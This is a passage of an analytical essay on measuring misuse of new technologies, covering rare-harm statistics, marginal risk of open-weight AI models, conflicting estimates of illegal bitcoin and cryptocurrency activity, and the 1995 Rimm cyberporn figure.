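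N × s is the volume of misuse, so anyone who can count misuse directly does not need the share. Using the volume also avoids the argument about what to divide by in cryptocurrency, because counting a lawful payment twice raises N and lowers s but leaves their product unchanged.

The average harm is more difficult to estimate, and early figures that count a ransom and a drug purchase alike ignore it.

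### When a few acts do most of the damage

Suppose that one misuse in 10,000 does $10 million of damage, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers, and that every other misuse does $50. The true average is then about $1,050. A researcher who averages the damage in 1,000 early cases can't get close to that figure. She has about a 90% chance of finding no severe cases and estimating the average at $50, and if she finds one, her estimate will be about $10,050.

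Surgeons have a similar problem with complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three, a shortcut from the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is above 30, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n.

The rule comes from calculating how common an event could be without having been observed. If each case has a probability p of being severe, the probability that n independent cases include no severe ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when np is about 3. If p were any larger, the chance of seeing no severe cases would be less than 5%.

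If the researcher finds no severe cases among 1,000 misuses, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of misuses are severe. With a million misuses in year 10, that limit would be consistent with anywhere from none to 3,000 severe cases. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need to examine three million misuses and find no severe cases, which is more misuses than occur in all of year 10.

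Even this weak limit holds only if later misuse resembles the early cases. If most users in year 1 are drug buyers and ransomware gangs arrive in year 5, the drug buyers' clean record can't be used to set a limit on the gangs' misuse. The early sample may also leave out the most capable offenders, because they may be the hardest to catch.

Treating the limit as a forecast would be a mistake, though. Multiplying 3,000 severe acts by $10 million gives $30 billion, but there is no particular reason to expect that figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that basing decisions on such upper bounds can backfire, and recommends using everything else known about the event. For a new technology, that might include how often similar attacks happened with older tools.

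Near misses can sometimes help with forecasting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically test AI models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries in each test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

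That is a good result for events too rare to appear in an ordinary test, but the method requires sending the same query to the same model many times. Nobody can rerun bitcoin's first five years to see how often a ransomware gang emerges. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will later send.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Some of the harm done with a new technology would have happened without it. The drug buyer in the earlier example gained $200 a year by switching from buying from a street dealer to buying with a digital currency. If he buys the same drugs either way, most of that gain is his convenience, and other people are hardly worse off. His early adoption is evidence that the currency is useful to him, but not that it adds much harm.

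Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what offenders could do with existing tools. If 95% of the $20 million of harm in year 1 would have happened with cash, the technology added only $1 million, despite a misuse share of 40%. If half of the $1 billion of harm in year 10 would have happened anyway, the technology added $500 million, although the share had fallen to 0.1%.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI models whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. Once a developer publishes them, it cannot take them back or monitor how people use them. Kapoor and colleagues ask how much risk such models add to that already posed by closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and by older tools such as web search.

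Their assessment has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, works out how much of that harm already occurs, and identifies the existing defences. She then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily the defences could adapt, and states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it isn't enough to show that open models increase the risk.

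Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases. The first is the use of AI to search software for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix the flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way, and judged the marginal risk low. The second is fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, and people had used a bot on the messaging app Telegram to create more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk considerable, because someone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone with a laptop can then use it.

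Both conclusions rest on comparing old and new tools, and neither requires knowing what share of an open model's users are criminals. The comparison does require evidence about what offenders would otherwise have done, which is often hard to get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to find, but says that most evaluations still fail to make the comparison systematically. Employees of Z.AI, which releases open models, helped write the paper, so this criticism does not come only from opponents of openness.

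Like an early misuse share, an early judgement of marginal risk can go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues said that their low figure for security flaws assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Such an attack can be carried out without finding new flaws, so it doesn't directly refute the 2024 judgement, but the absence of known cases is no longer a good reason to feel reassured.

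Open models have also become more capable relative to closed ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model it tested in 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. A small gap has mixed implications for marginal risk, because an open model then offers attackers little that closed models don't, but the developers of closed models can monitor their use and shut down accounts.

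### Compared with what?

Much of the later debate concerns the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The choice matters because small increases compound. If each of twenty successive models raises the risk of some attack by 5% over the one before, every model looks acceptable compared with its predecessor, but by the twentieth the risk is more than two and a half times what it was at the start.

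OpenAI published its gpt-oss models after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard "a moving target". The essay *marginal risk is bs* goes further and argues that a developer can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps. In its example, ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, and the total rises by 10%. The essay acknowledges that this arithmetic is crude because the companies' risks overlap, but its point about small steps doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

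*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six AI companies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models. Some say they might relax their safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. According to Williams and colleagues, relaxing them would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if offenders know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They doubt that all three conditions hold.

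The same conditions are useful for assessing older technologies. A drug buyer knows about cash and can easily go back to it, but a ransomware gang extorting a hospital on another continent can't switch to banknotes so easily. The critics' objections therefore apply mainly to baselines that are updated with each new release. Comparing a technology with the tools that existed before it avoids the problem of small steps, although the comparison gets harder as people forget how they managed without the technology.

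### What the share is still good for

Even if harm is what matters, a government deciding whether to ban a technology also has to consider its lawful users. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh the benefits of an open model against its marginal risk, or account for what would be lost by not releasing it. The share helps here because 1 − s is the proportion of uses that are lawful.

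Let v be the average value of a lawful use, over and above the user's next best option. A ban that stops all use prevents N × s × h of harm and destroys N × (1 − s) × v of benefit. N appears on both sides, so it cancels, and the ban does more good than harm only if

s × h > (1 − s) × v

This means a ban is worthwhile in year 1 if the average lawful use is worth less than about $33, but in year 10 only if it is worth less than about $1. A legislator who values the average lawful use at $10 should therefore support a ban in year 1 and oppose one in year 10, even though the harm is fifty times greater by then.

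Marginal risk changes the answer again. If a ban in year 1 would prevent only the $1 million of harm that the technology added, the threshold falls from $33 to about $1.67, and the same legislator should oppose that ban too. So the share is one of several things she needs to know.

The number of uses matters again when a measure has a fixed cost. A police unit costing $100 million a year could not pay for itself in year 1, when total harm is $20 million. In year 10, it would pay for itself by preventing a tenth of the harm.

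When a measure is aimed only at offenders, the share also affects what proportion of the uses it blocks are lawful. Suppose a company screens every use with software that blocks 95% of misuses and 1% of lawful uses. In year 1 it blocks 380,000 misuses and 6,000 lawful uses, so fewer than 2% of the blocked uses are lawful. In year 10 the same software blocks 950,000 misuses and almost 10 million lawful uses, so about 91% of the blocked uses are lawful.

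A low share is therefore a reason to choose restrictions carefully, not to reject them all. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Requiring developers to test a model before release, for example, burdens lawful users much less than a ban.

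An early share can badly understate how much lawful use a permanent ban would prevent. A ban in year 1 stops 600,000 lawful uses that year, but it also prevents the 999 million that would have followed in year 10, which are not included in any early measurement.

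## Cryptocurrency: did the illegal share fall, or was it never so high?

Bitcoin offers an unusually good test of the three views because anyone can use its public record to measure the early years with methods nobody had at the time. But researchers who have done so disagree. Foley and colleagues attributed 46% of transactions up to April 2017 to illegal activity. The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar concluded that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of bitcoin's real volume. If their figure also held in the early years, the illegal share was never high.

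### How Foley and colleagues found the offenders

Foley and colleagues started with users they could tie directly to crime. They identified 1,016 through court records and news reports of police seizures, many of them from the FBI's raid on the darknet market Silk Road in October 2013. Just over six million more had sent bitcoin to, or received it from, the central accounts of 17 darknet markets, which hold a buyer's money until the seller ships the goods. Another 448 had posted their bitcoin addresses on darknet forums, for example to advertise or to complain about an undelivered purchase.

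These known offenders, mostly darknet customers and sellers, were just under 6% of bitcoin's users, but they made 32% of the transactions and moved 13% of the money. These figures leave out other offenders, whose number had to be estimated. The sample contains few money launderers, thieves or ransomware gangs, and Foley and colleagues warn that they probably underestimate those crimes.

They then used two methods to estimate how many offenders the sample had missed. The network method is based on who trades with whom. It starts with the known offenders in an illegal group and everyone else in a legal group, then checks each user in turn. A user stays in her group if its members account for at least as large a share of her transactions as they do of all transactions. Otherwise she moves to the other group. The process repeats until nobody moves during a full pass.

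Suppose the legal group accounts for 60% of all transactions, and one of its users makes 50% of her transactions with other members. Her share is below 60%, so she moves to the illegal group, even though she deals with lawful users as often as with offenders.

The other method, detection-controlled estimation, comes from research on tax evasion and similar offences, where investigators see only the people they catch. To appear among the known offenders, a user has to be an offender and someone has to detect him. If I is the probability that a user is mainly involved in crime, and D is the probability that someone detects him if he is, then

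P(known offender) = I × D

The share of users known to be offenders is the share who offend multiplied by the share of offenders who are caught, and the sample shows only the result. If 6% of users are known offenders, perhaps 6% offend and the police caught them all, or perhaps 24% offend and the police caught a quarter. To tell these apart, the researchers need facts about users that help predict one of the two shares but not the other. For offending, they can use whether a user "tumbles" bitcoins, which means paying a service to send them back to a different address so that they are harder to trace. Tumbling is a sign of crime, but it gave no protection against seizure, because the police took everything in a market's central accounts. For detection, they can use whether someone began using bitcoin before the Silk Road raid, since later arrivals could be caught only in later seizures.

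I and D both depend on a user's characteristics, such as how often he trades and whether he keeps dealing with the same people. The researchers chose the weights on those characteristics that make the actual sample most likely, which means maximising

log L = Σ log(I × D) over known offenders + Σ log(1 − I × D) over everyone else

The network method classed 29% of users as mainly illegal, and the detection method 23%. The commonly quoted 26% is the average of the two. Their estimates of the illegal share of transactions were nearly the same, at 45.7% and 46.7%. Foley and colleagues regard this agreement as strong support because the methods rest on different assumptions. The support is somewhat weaker than it looks, since both methods start from the same known offenders and group addresses into users in the same way, and an error in the offender data or the grouping would affect both results.

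### When the share fell

The 46% is an eight-year average, and the early share was much higher. For much of the period from 2009 to 2017, illegal activity made up 60% to 80% of transactions, and nearly half of users were offenders. The average is lower because so many lawful users arrived in the last two years.

The illegal share of bitcoin use rose from 2011, as darknet markets spread; Silk Road opened that January. Foley and colleagues also found a high illegal share in 2009 but attach little importance to it, because hardly anyone used bitcoin then. Their methods classify users rather than individual transactions, so some of the people counted as offenders in 2009 probably committed their offences later.

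Illegal use of bitcoin began to grow strongly three or four years before lawful use did. This is good evidence that offenders were early to adopt it for payments. Selection by need easily explains this, because a drug market that couldn't take bank cards had much more use for bitcoin than a bookshop did.

Lawful users then arrived very quickly.

| | Start of 2016 | April 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
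| Illegal users | 21 million | 27 million | 6 million |
| Legal users | 21 million | 77 million | 56 million |
| Illegal share of users | 50% | 26% | |

Offenders were half of all users at the start of 2016 but only about a tenth of those added over the next sixteen months. A forecaster who assumed that newcomers would resemble existing users would have overestimated the offenders' share of newcomers about fivefold.

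The totals for April 2017 nearly equal the number of users in the whole record since 2009, so they appear to include people who had stopped using bitcoin. A running total can't fall, so the rise from 21 to 27 million is not by itself evidence that misuse was growing. But Foley and colleagues found that the amount of illegal activity in April 2017 was close to its all-time high. Lawful use grew faster and diluted the illegal share. They also found that the illegal share was lower when more people were searching Google for "bitcoin", a sign of interest from ordinary users and speculators.

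### Why another count gave less than 3%

In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2021) used the same record but matched addresses to 1,043 known businesses and criminal operations rather than inferring who might be an offender. Their list included 393 exchanges, 151 darknet markets and illegal services, 227 ransomware attackers and 35 scammers. They then removed all transfers that did not move bitcoin from one owner to another, which made up about 90% of the volume.

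Much of that 90% is change, which goes back to the payer. The rest comes from what analysts call peeling chains. Suppose an exchange holds 100 bitcoins at one address. It pays a customer one bitcoin and moves the other 99 to a new address, then pays the next customer from there and moves 98, and so on. After ten customers it has paid out 10 bitcoins, but the blockchain shows 955 bitcoins moving. Hackers build similar chains to make stolen money harder to follow.

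Trading made up most of the remaining 10%. Since 2015, exchanges and similar businesses had accounted for 75% to 80% of that 10%, while illegal transactions, scams and gambling together came to less than 3%. Some of the gambling was presumably lawful, so the illegal part was smaller. A revised version, *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2022), kept both the 90% and the 3%.

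They give two reasons for finding so much less crime than Foley and colleagues. First, Foley and colleagues removed all trades with exchanges because they wanted to study payments for goods and services, and this left out most of what people do with bitcoin. Second, the network method can't distinguish a real user from an address that an offender uses for a few hours to hide a trail.

For example, suppose a drug seller receives $1,000 and passes it through nine new addresses before cashing out, while a bookshop receives $1,000 and cashes out directly. Half of the sales are illegal, but the blockchain shows ten transfers of $1,000 on the seller's side and one on the bookshop's. Each of the nine new addresses also looks like a user who deals only with offenders. An analyst who mistakes these addresses for real users will conclude that 91% of transactions are illegal.

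Lawful businesses also create such chains, including the exchanges Coinbase and Kraken and many of the groups that process bitcoin transactions. The extra transfers therefore inflate the counts of both legal and illegal activity. Makarov and Schoar believe the illegal count is especially inflated, based on tracing money from Hydra Market, a large darknet market, through networks of short-lived addresses.

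Their criticism applies most directly to the network method. Detection-controlled estimation doesn't label an address criminal because of its links to other addresses, yet it gave nearly the same illegal share of transactions. This only partly answers the criticism, because that method also treats each short-lived address as a separate user and takes moving bitcoins between one's own addresses as a sign of crime.

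### Comparing like with like

The 3% is a share of value, so it should be compared with the 23% of dollar volume that Foley and colleagues attributed to illegal users, rather than with the 46%, which is a share of transactions.

Exchange trades account for much of the remaining gap. If trading is 75% to 80% of real volume, excluding it raises an illegal share of 3% to between 12% and 15%. This conversion is rough because the studies cover different years, and Foley and colleagues also left out offenders' own dealings with exchanges. Still, it suggests that the two studies' estimates differ by a factor closer to two than to fifteen.

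The two studies differ far more about the amount. Foley and colleagues estimated that illegal users were moving $76 billion a year in April 2017, and compared this with the roughly $100 billion Americans spent on illegal drugs in 2010. Makarov and Schoar traced about $2.2 billion to criminals in 2020, of which $1.6 billion went to darknet markets and services, $550 million to scams and $16 million to ransoms. Foley and colleagues' estimate is about 35 times Makarov and Schoar's, although it is for an earlier year.

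Part of this gap comes from offenders whom Makarov and Schoar could not identify, but repeated transfers probably explain much of it. If every payment, lawful or not, appears ten times on the blockchain, the estimated illegal share is correct but the illegal amount is ten times too high. The $76 billion is therefore much less reliable than the 23%. It is hard to believe that darknet markets, after six years, were handling three quarters as much money as the entire American drug trade.

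Makarov and Schoar's breakdown also begins only in 2015, so it can't show how much of bitcoin's use was illegal while Silk Road was open. In the years it covers, crime was a small part of all bitcoin activity, most of which was speculation, but a much larger part of what people bought with bitcoin. Foley and colleagues may have overestimated the illegal share of those purchases, but that share did fall, since they applied the same methods to every year and lawful use grew several times as fast as illegal use after 2015.

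### The move to Monero

Some of the fall may have come from offenders leaving bitcoin for other currencies, such as Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the real sender of a payment among several possible ones. AlphaBay, one of the largest darknet markets, began accepting Monero on 22 August 2016.

Foley and colleagues compared bitcoin transactions in the eight weeks before and the eight weeks after that date. Because other things were changing in bitcoin at the time, they used lawful users as a control group, assuming that AlphaBay's decision would not affect them. Relative to lawful users, illegal users made about 90,000 fewer bitcoin transactions a day, a quick drop of about 41% from about 217,000.

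That is a very large effect for one market's decision, and Foley and colleagues suggest several reasons for caution. Other markets probably began accepting Monero around the same time, the payments that switched may have been small, and some users may have returned to bitcoin later. They also cite a darknet market operator who said in early 2017 that bitcoin made up 98% of transactions. If that was typical, Monero can't have kept two fifths of the illegal trade for long.

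When a drug dealer switches from bitcoin to Monero, bitcoin's misuse share falls just as it would if he had stopped dealing, so a fall in that share can overstate the decline in criminal use of cryptocurrency. Newer industry totals also miss this switch. TRM Labs adds up stolen funds and transfers to criminals on five blockchains, excluding Monero's.

### Annual totals that keep changing

Chainalysis and TRM Labs publish the most widely quoted totals for recent years, and revise them upwards as they link more addresses to crime.

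| Illegal receipts | Chainalysis, first estimate | Chainalysis, a year later | TRM Labs, in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | $73.3 billion |
| 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | $64.5 billion |
| 2025 | $154 billion | | $158 billion |

*The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* showed an apparent drop in illegal receipts, from $46.1 billion in 2023 to $40.9 billion in 2024, but Chainalysis warned that 2024 would probably turn out to be a record year. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* gives a revised 2024 figure of $57.2 billion, which turns the drop into a rise. Revisions raised the first estimates by 90% for 2023 and 40% for 2024, so a first estimate is almost useless for judging whether crime rose or fell by a tenth or even a quarter.

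The two companies do not agree on the trend either. TRM estimates that illegal receipts fell every year, from $85.9 billion in 2021 to $64.5 billion in 2024, while Chainalysis' revised figures rise from 2023 to 2024. Transparency International U.S.'s *Crypto Asset Report 7.1* (2026) reasonably concludes that the scale is significant "even if no single estimate captures it precisely".

The estimates are also uncertain because they depend on which transactions count towards total volume. For 2025, Chainalysis puts the illegal share at under 1% of all volume, while TRM puts it at 1.2% of a narrower total. TRM now counts only activity that involves services and wallets it can identify, or that clearly behaves like a service. This excludes peeling chains, transfers inside exchanges and trades that people make with themselves to fake demand. TRM accepts that it also excludes some genuine payments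 between individuals. A smaller denominator raises the share, so the 1.2% is not comparable with percentages TRM published under its old method.

TRM's other measure, which was 2.7% for 2025, divides by the money leaving exchanges instead, so it is less sensitive to how often traders move the same funds. Suppose customers withdraw $100 from an exchange and send $3 of it to a fraudster, while trading programs transfer the other $97 ten times. The fraudster receives 0.3% of the $973 in transfers but 3% of the money withdrawn. The measure is not strictly a share, because criminals can also receive money that never left an exchange.

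By TRM's figures, both measures have roughly halved since 2023, one from 2.4% to 1.2% and the other from 6.0% to 2.7%. Nearly all of the fall came in 2024. The drop from 1.3% in 2024 to 1.2% in 2025 is too small to be meaningful, since raising the illegal total for 2025 by a tenth would cancel it. The percentages imply that the volume TRM divides by grew from about $5 trillion in 2024 to about $13 trillion in 2025. Without that growth, the illegal share would have more than doubled.

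### How much of the 2025 record was new crime?

Payments to sanctioned entities account for most of the jump in 2025. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) reports that they rose by 694%, and Crowdfund Insider's *Sanctions Evasion by States Drove Crypto Crime with Nearly 700% YoY Jump* (2026) puts them at $104 billion or more, which implies about $13 billion in 2024. Excluding these payments, crime rose from about $44 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025, an increase of 13%, compared with 162% for the total. The true rise in other crime is probably larger, because Chainalysis has had a year longer to find the crimes of 2024.

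TRM's total for 2025 depends heavily on A7A5, a Russian stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency, in this case the rouble). TRM attributes $72 billion of that year's illegal receipts to A7A5. Without it, the total would be $86 billion, almost exactly what it was in 2021.

People really did move the $72 billion, and A7A5 itself grew rapidly, so the figure reflects more than a change in the law. But the payments count as illegal because of sanctions, and TRM says they include trade in line with Russian state policy as well as attempts to evade sanctions. Much of the rise came from new sanctions listings, including those of the payment company A7; the Prince Group, a criminal organisation based in Cambodia; and Grinex, the sanctioned Russian exchange Garantex under a new name.

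TRM does not say how much of the increase came from new listings, better tracing or new conduct, so outsiders cannot break down the $158 billion. Its figures for other crimes give some idea of the underlying trend. From 2024 to 2025, stolen funds rose by 31%, darknet market receipts by 20%, and sales of other illegal goods and services by 12%. Sanctions-related receipts rose by more than 400%.

### From drug markets to sanctioned states

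Darknet markets and services received nearly three quarters of the illegal bitcoin money that Makarov and Schoar traced for 2020. In 2025, sanctioned entities received about two thirds of Chainalysis' illegal total and three fifths of TRM's. The comparison is loose because the later totals cover several currencies, but no plausible correction would put darknet markets back in first place. Garcia (2026) describes a shift from individuals moving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars to states moving hundreds of millions or even billions.

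Scams have also become a major part of the illegal economy. According to DL News, the crimes in Chainalysis' total include "pig-butchering", a fraud in which the offender spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before proposing an investment. They also include terrorist financing and payments for child abuse material.

All these offenders need to turn their takings into money they can spend, and specialists now do it for them. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis' estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion through cryptocurrency in 2025, with Chinese-language networks handling $16.1 billion. TRM gives a much higher figure for Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks, more than $103 billion in 2025, up from $123 million in 2020. Adding these sums to the totals for illegal receipts would count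 much of the money twice, which is why TRM excludes laundering from its total.

According to Chainalysis, states that want to evade sanctions now use laundering services that criminals first built for cybercrime and organised crime, and also build their own. Early misuse can therefore shape later misuse even when the offenders and their purposes differ.

The currencies offenders use have also changed. Particle.news' *Illicit Crypto Hit $154 Billion in 2025 as Sanctioned States Moved On‑Chain* reports Chainalysis' estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of illegal volume in 2025, which leaves about $25 billion for bitcoin and all other cryptocurrencies. PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions* attributes this to the dominance of stablecoins in cryptocurrency use generally, so offenders seem to be following other users.

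A serious drawback of stablecoins for criminals is that the company behind one can freeze it. This mattered in the theft of about $6.4 billion from Binance, one of the largest exchanges, on 29 October 2026. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls it the largest hack in cryptocurrency's history and attributes it to the North Korean group TraderTraitor. Billions of dollars of what was stolen were in stablecoins. The thieves hurriedly exchanged $325 million of these for only $285 million of ether, which no company can freeze. The first freezes came less than an hour after the theft began. Sanctioned Russian businesses have a similar reason to prefer A7A5, which TRM describes as part of a strategy to depend less on dollar stablecoins.

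### What each of the three views gets right

Cryptocurrency supports the first view on timing. Offenders took up bitcoin years before most lawful users did, because it met a need that banks and cards did not. Some early kinds of misuse have also lasted. Darknet markets, for example, were still growing in 2025. But someone who had studied Silk Road in 2013 would have had little reason to expect a sanctioned state to move tens of billions of dollars through a rouble stablecoin.

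The first view may also be right that misuse still accounts for a large share of purchases made with bitcoin, though current figures can't show this. The lawful users who diluted the illegal share came mostly to speculate, and few of them seem to have given up their bank cards. To measure misuse among purchases, researchers would need to repeat Foley and colleagues' study on recent years, leaving out exchange trades and short-lived addresses.

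Supporters of the second view were right that the illegal share would fall, and bitcoin is better evidence for them than pagers are because the share was measured before and after ordinary users arrived. But most of the drop from 46% to 1% comes from measuring money instead of transactions, adding exchange trades to the denominator and counting only identified offenders. The halving of the illegal share of users in sixteen months is better evidence, although criminals moving to Monero may have contributed to it.

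The third view fits the years since 2024 best, when the illegal share barely changed while the recorded amount more than doubled. The Binance theft alone was more than twice the $2.87 billion that TRM recorded from nearly 150 hacks in 2025. It equals about 0.05% of the volume TRM uses to calculate the share, so Binance's customers could not have foreseen the theft from a forecast of the share.

But the amount is no easier to measure than the share. The estimates for 2017 and 2020 differ 35-fold, Chainalysis nearly doubled its figure for 2023 within a year, and almost half of TRM's record total for 2025 consists of transfers in one token, A7A5. The amount also doesn't measure harm. TRM counts a dollar that a fraudster takes from a pensioner the same as a dollar's worth of A7A5 that one Russian importer sends another, so a forecaster who cares about harm would have to estimate the damage from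 each kind of crime separately.

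## The early web: the pornography figures of 1995 and the later record

The early internet left no public record like bitcoin's. The best-known figure for pornography there in 1995 was 83.5%, from Marty Rimm, who studied electrical engineering as an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. By the end of June, the figure had appeared in a Time magazine cover story and been cited on the floor of the US Senate. It was presented there as the pornographic share of 900,000 pictures, although Rimm had calculated it from about 5,000.

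### What 83.5% was a percentage of

Rimm studied Usenet and adult bulletin boards, which worked quite differently. Usenet was a collection of thousands of public discussion groups, called newsgroups, which many people could read for free over the internet. Adult bulletin boards were private computers that customers dialled by telephone, typically paying $10 to $30 a month. Most of the boards Rimm studied did not connect their customers to the internet.

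The 83.5% figure came only from Usenet. McCullagh, in *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, quotes Rimm's sentence giving the figure and explains that it covers 32 newsgroups. Rimm considered 17 of them pornographic. He counted 4,206 image posts in those 17, or 83.5% of the total, so the other 15 must have had about 830. He was apparently classifying newsgroups rather than pictures, in which case any picture posted in a pornographic group would have counted as pornography, whatever it showed.

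Most of Rimm's data came from the bulletin boards. His team collected 917,410 listings, which were short descriptions that the boards' operators wrote of their files, and used a computer program to sort them by the words they contained. The team also checked the descriptions against about 10,000 images. The listings are evidence of what kinds of pornography the boards offered and, for about half of the files, how often customers downloaded them. They can't show how common pornography was anywhere else, because Rimm chose boards that sold it.

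Time told readers in consecutive sentences that the team had surveyed 917,410 items and that 83.5% of the pictures on certain newsgroups were pornographic, without explaining that the items did not come from those newsgroups. Senator Charles Grassley (1995) merged the two figures in *Cyberporn*, a speech to the Senate on 26 June, saying that 83.5% of 900,000 images were pornographic and that "these are all on the Internet". That would be about 750,000 pornographic pictures, nearly 180 times as many as Rimm had counted on Usenet.

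Time could have avoided the confusion. According to the Associated Press's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995), Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the Time story, had included a sentence distinguishing bulletin boards from Usenet and the internet, but he cut it because he needed to lose 50 lines and thought it clunky. In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), Elmer-DeWitt called the story the worst he had written in 35 years.

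The same article, Time's *Online Erotica*, also contained much lower figures. It reported that pornographic image files were about 3% of Usenet messages and that Usenet was 11.5% of internet traffic. McCullagh complains that Time never multiplied the two, which would have given less than half of one per cent.

But that multiplication is also wrong, because 3% is a share of messages and 11.5% is a share of data, and a picture takes up far more data than a typed comment. Rimm estimated that newsgroups with pornographic images made up 22% of Usenet's data, and 22% of 11.5% is about 2.5% of all traffic. This is about seven times the critics' figure and about a thirtieth of the one Grassley quoted.

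### The critics

Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who studied online marketing at Vanderbilt University, listed their objections in *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (1995). McCullagh reports that they considered the study an analysis of descriptions of pictures on selected American adult boards and thought nobody could generalise from it to anything wider. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, made the same objection in *JournoPorn* (1995). He compared drawing conclusions about the "Information Superhighway" from 68 adult boards to drawing conclusions about print from the adult bookshops of Times Square.

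Godwin was campaigning against internet censorship, so he had a reason to want the study discredited. This objection doesn't depend on trusting him, because anyone with a copy of the study could check where the data came from, but hardly anyone had a copy. Rimm published in the Georgetown Law Journal, which students edited and which did not send articles to outside experts. Time agreed to keep the text secret in return for an exclusive. Godwin asked to see it before publication but couldn't. When a Time reporter interviewed Hoffman, she criticised the methods from what she knew of an abstract, and Elmer-DeWitt discounted her criticism partly because she had not read the study.

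One of the weaker objections is Godwin's argument, repeated by McCullagh, that Rimm could not be the first to measure online pornography and also detect a trend towards more extreme material. One survey usually can't reveal a trend, but the boards' listings included the date each file first appeared, so Rimm could have traced what the boards had added over time.

Godwin was most suspicious of a footnote in which Rimm warned that other researchers might find the study hard to repeat. Prosecutors had recently gone after several operators, and Rimm said some boards had moved their material out of public view in response. Godwin pointed out that if a later study found less pornography, Rimm could say the rest had gone into hiding. The complaint is fair, since Rimm's claim was unsupported, but offenders do sometimes move from one tool to another. This is called displacement, and it happened when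 some drug buyers left bitcoin for Monero.

### From the Senate to the Supreme Court

The Senate passed the Communications Decency Act, Congress's first attempt to regulate what people could publish on the internet, before most senators could have heard of Rimm. The dates therefore don't support the claim, sometimes made, that his figure was to blame for the Act. Senator James Exon had asked a friend to download some of the cruder pictures available online, put them in a blue folder, and invited other senators to look. The Senate then passed his measure by 84 votes to 16, and Time reported the vote in the same article that made Rimm famous. In 2015 Elmer-DeWitt recalled that the folder contained Rimm's findings, but his own 1995 article contradicts this.

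Grassley used the figure to support a separate bill of his own. He chaired a hearing on it on 24 July, which CDT's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Cyberporn Hearing* (1995) describes as the first ever on children's access to inappropriate material on the internet. The Senate had therefore voted on Exon's bill before holding any hearing on the subject. Rimm did not testify. By then Carnegie Mellon had announced an investigation of his research, and 21stC's *Cyberporn study* reports that Grassley took him off the witness list.

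Congress passed the Communications Decency Act on 1 February 1996, and President Clinton signed it a week later. Bilstad (1997), in *Obscenity and Indecency in a Digital Age*, explains that anyone who sent obscene or indecent material that minors could see risked a fine of up to $250,000 and two years in prison. Distributing obscene material or child pornography was already a crime. The new and controversial part was the ban on "indecent" material, which adults have a constitutional right to read. Groups that discussed AIDS or breast cancer online feared the ban would apply to them.

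The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), two years after Grassley's speech. John Paul Stevens wrote for seven justices, and the other two dissented in part. According to Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, Stevens held that the Act was too vague and that the government could protect children without restricting what adults said to one another.

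None of these reasons depends on how much of the internet was pornographic. That share is also a poor measure of how likely a child was to come across pornography by chance, because people do not see online pictures at random. *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* repeats a lower court's finding that users seldom meet such content "by accident" and that almost all sexually explicit images come with warnings. Pictures on Usenet were especially hard to see by accident because they arrived as long strings of letters and symbols, which the reader had to convert into an image with a separate program.

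### Counting what people search for

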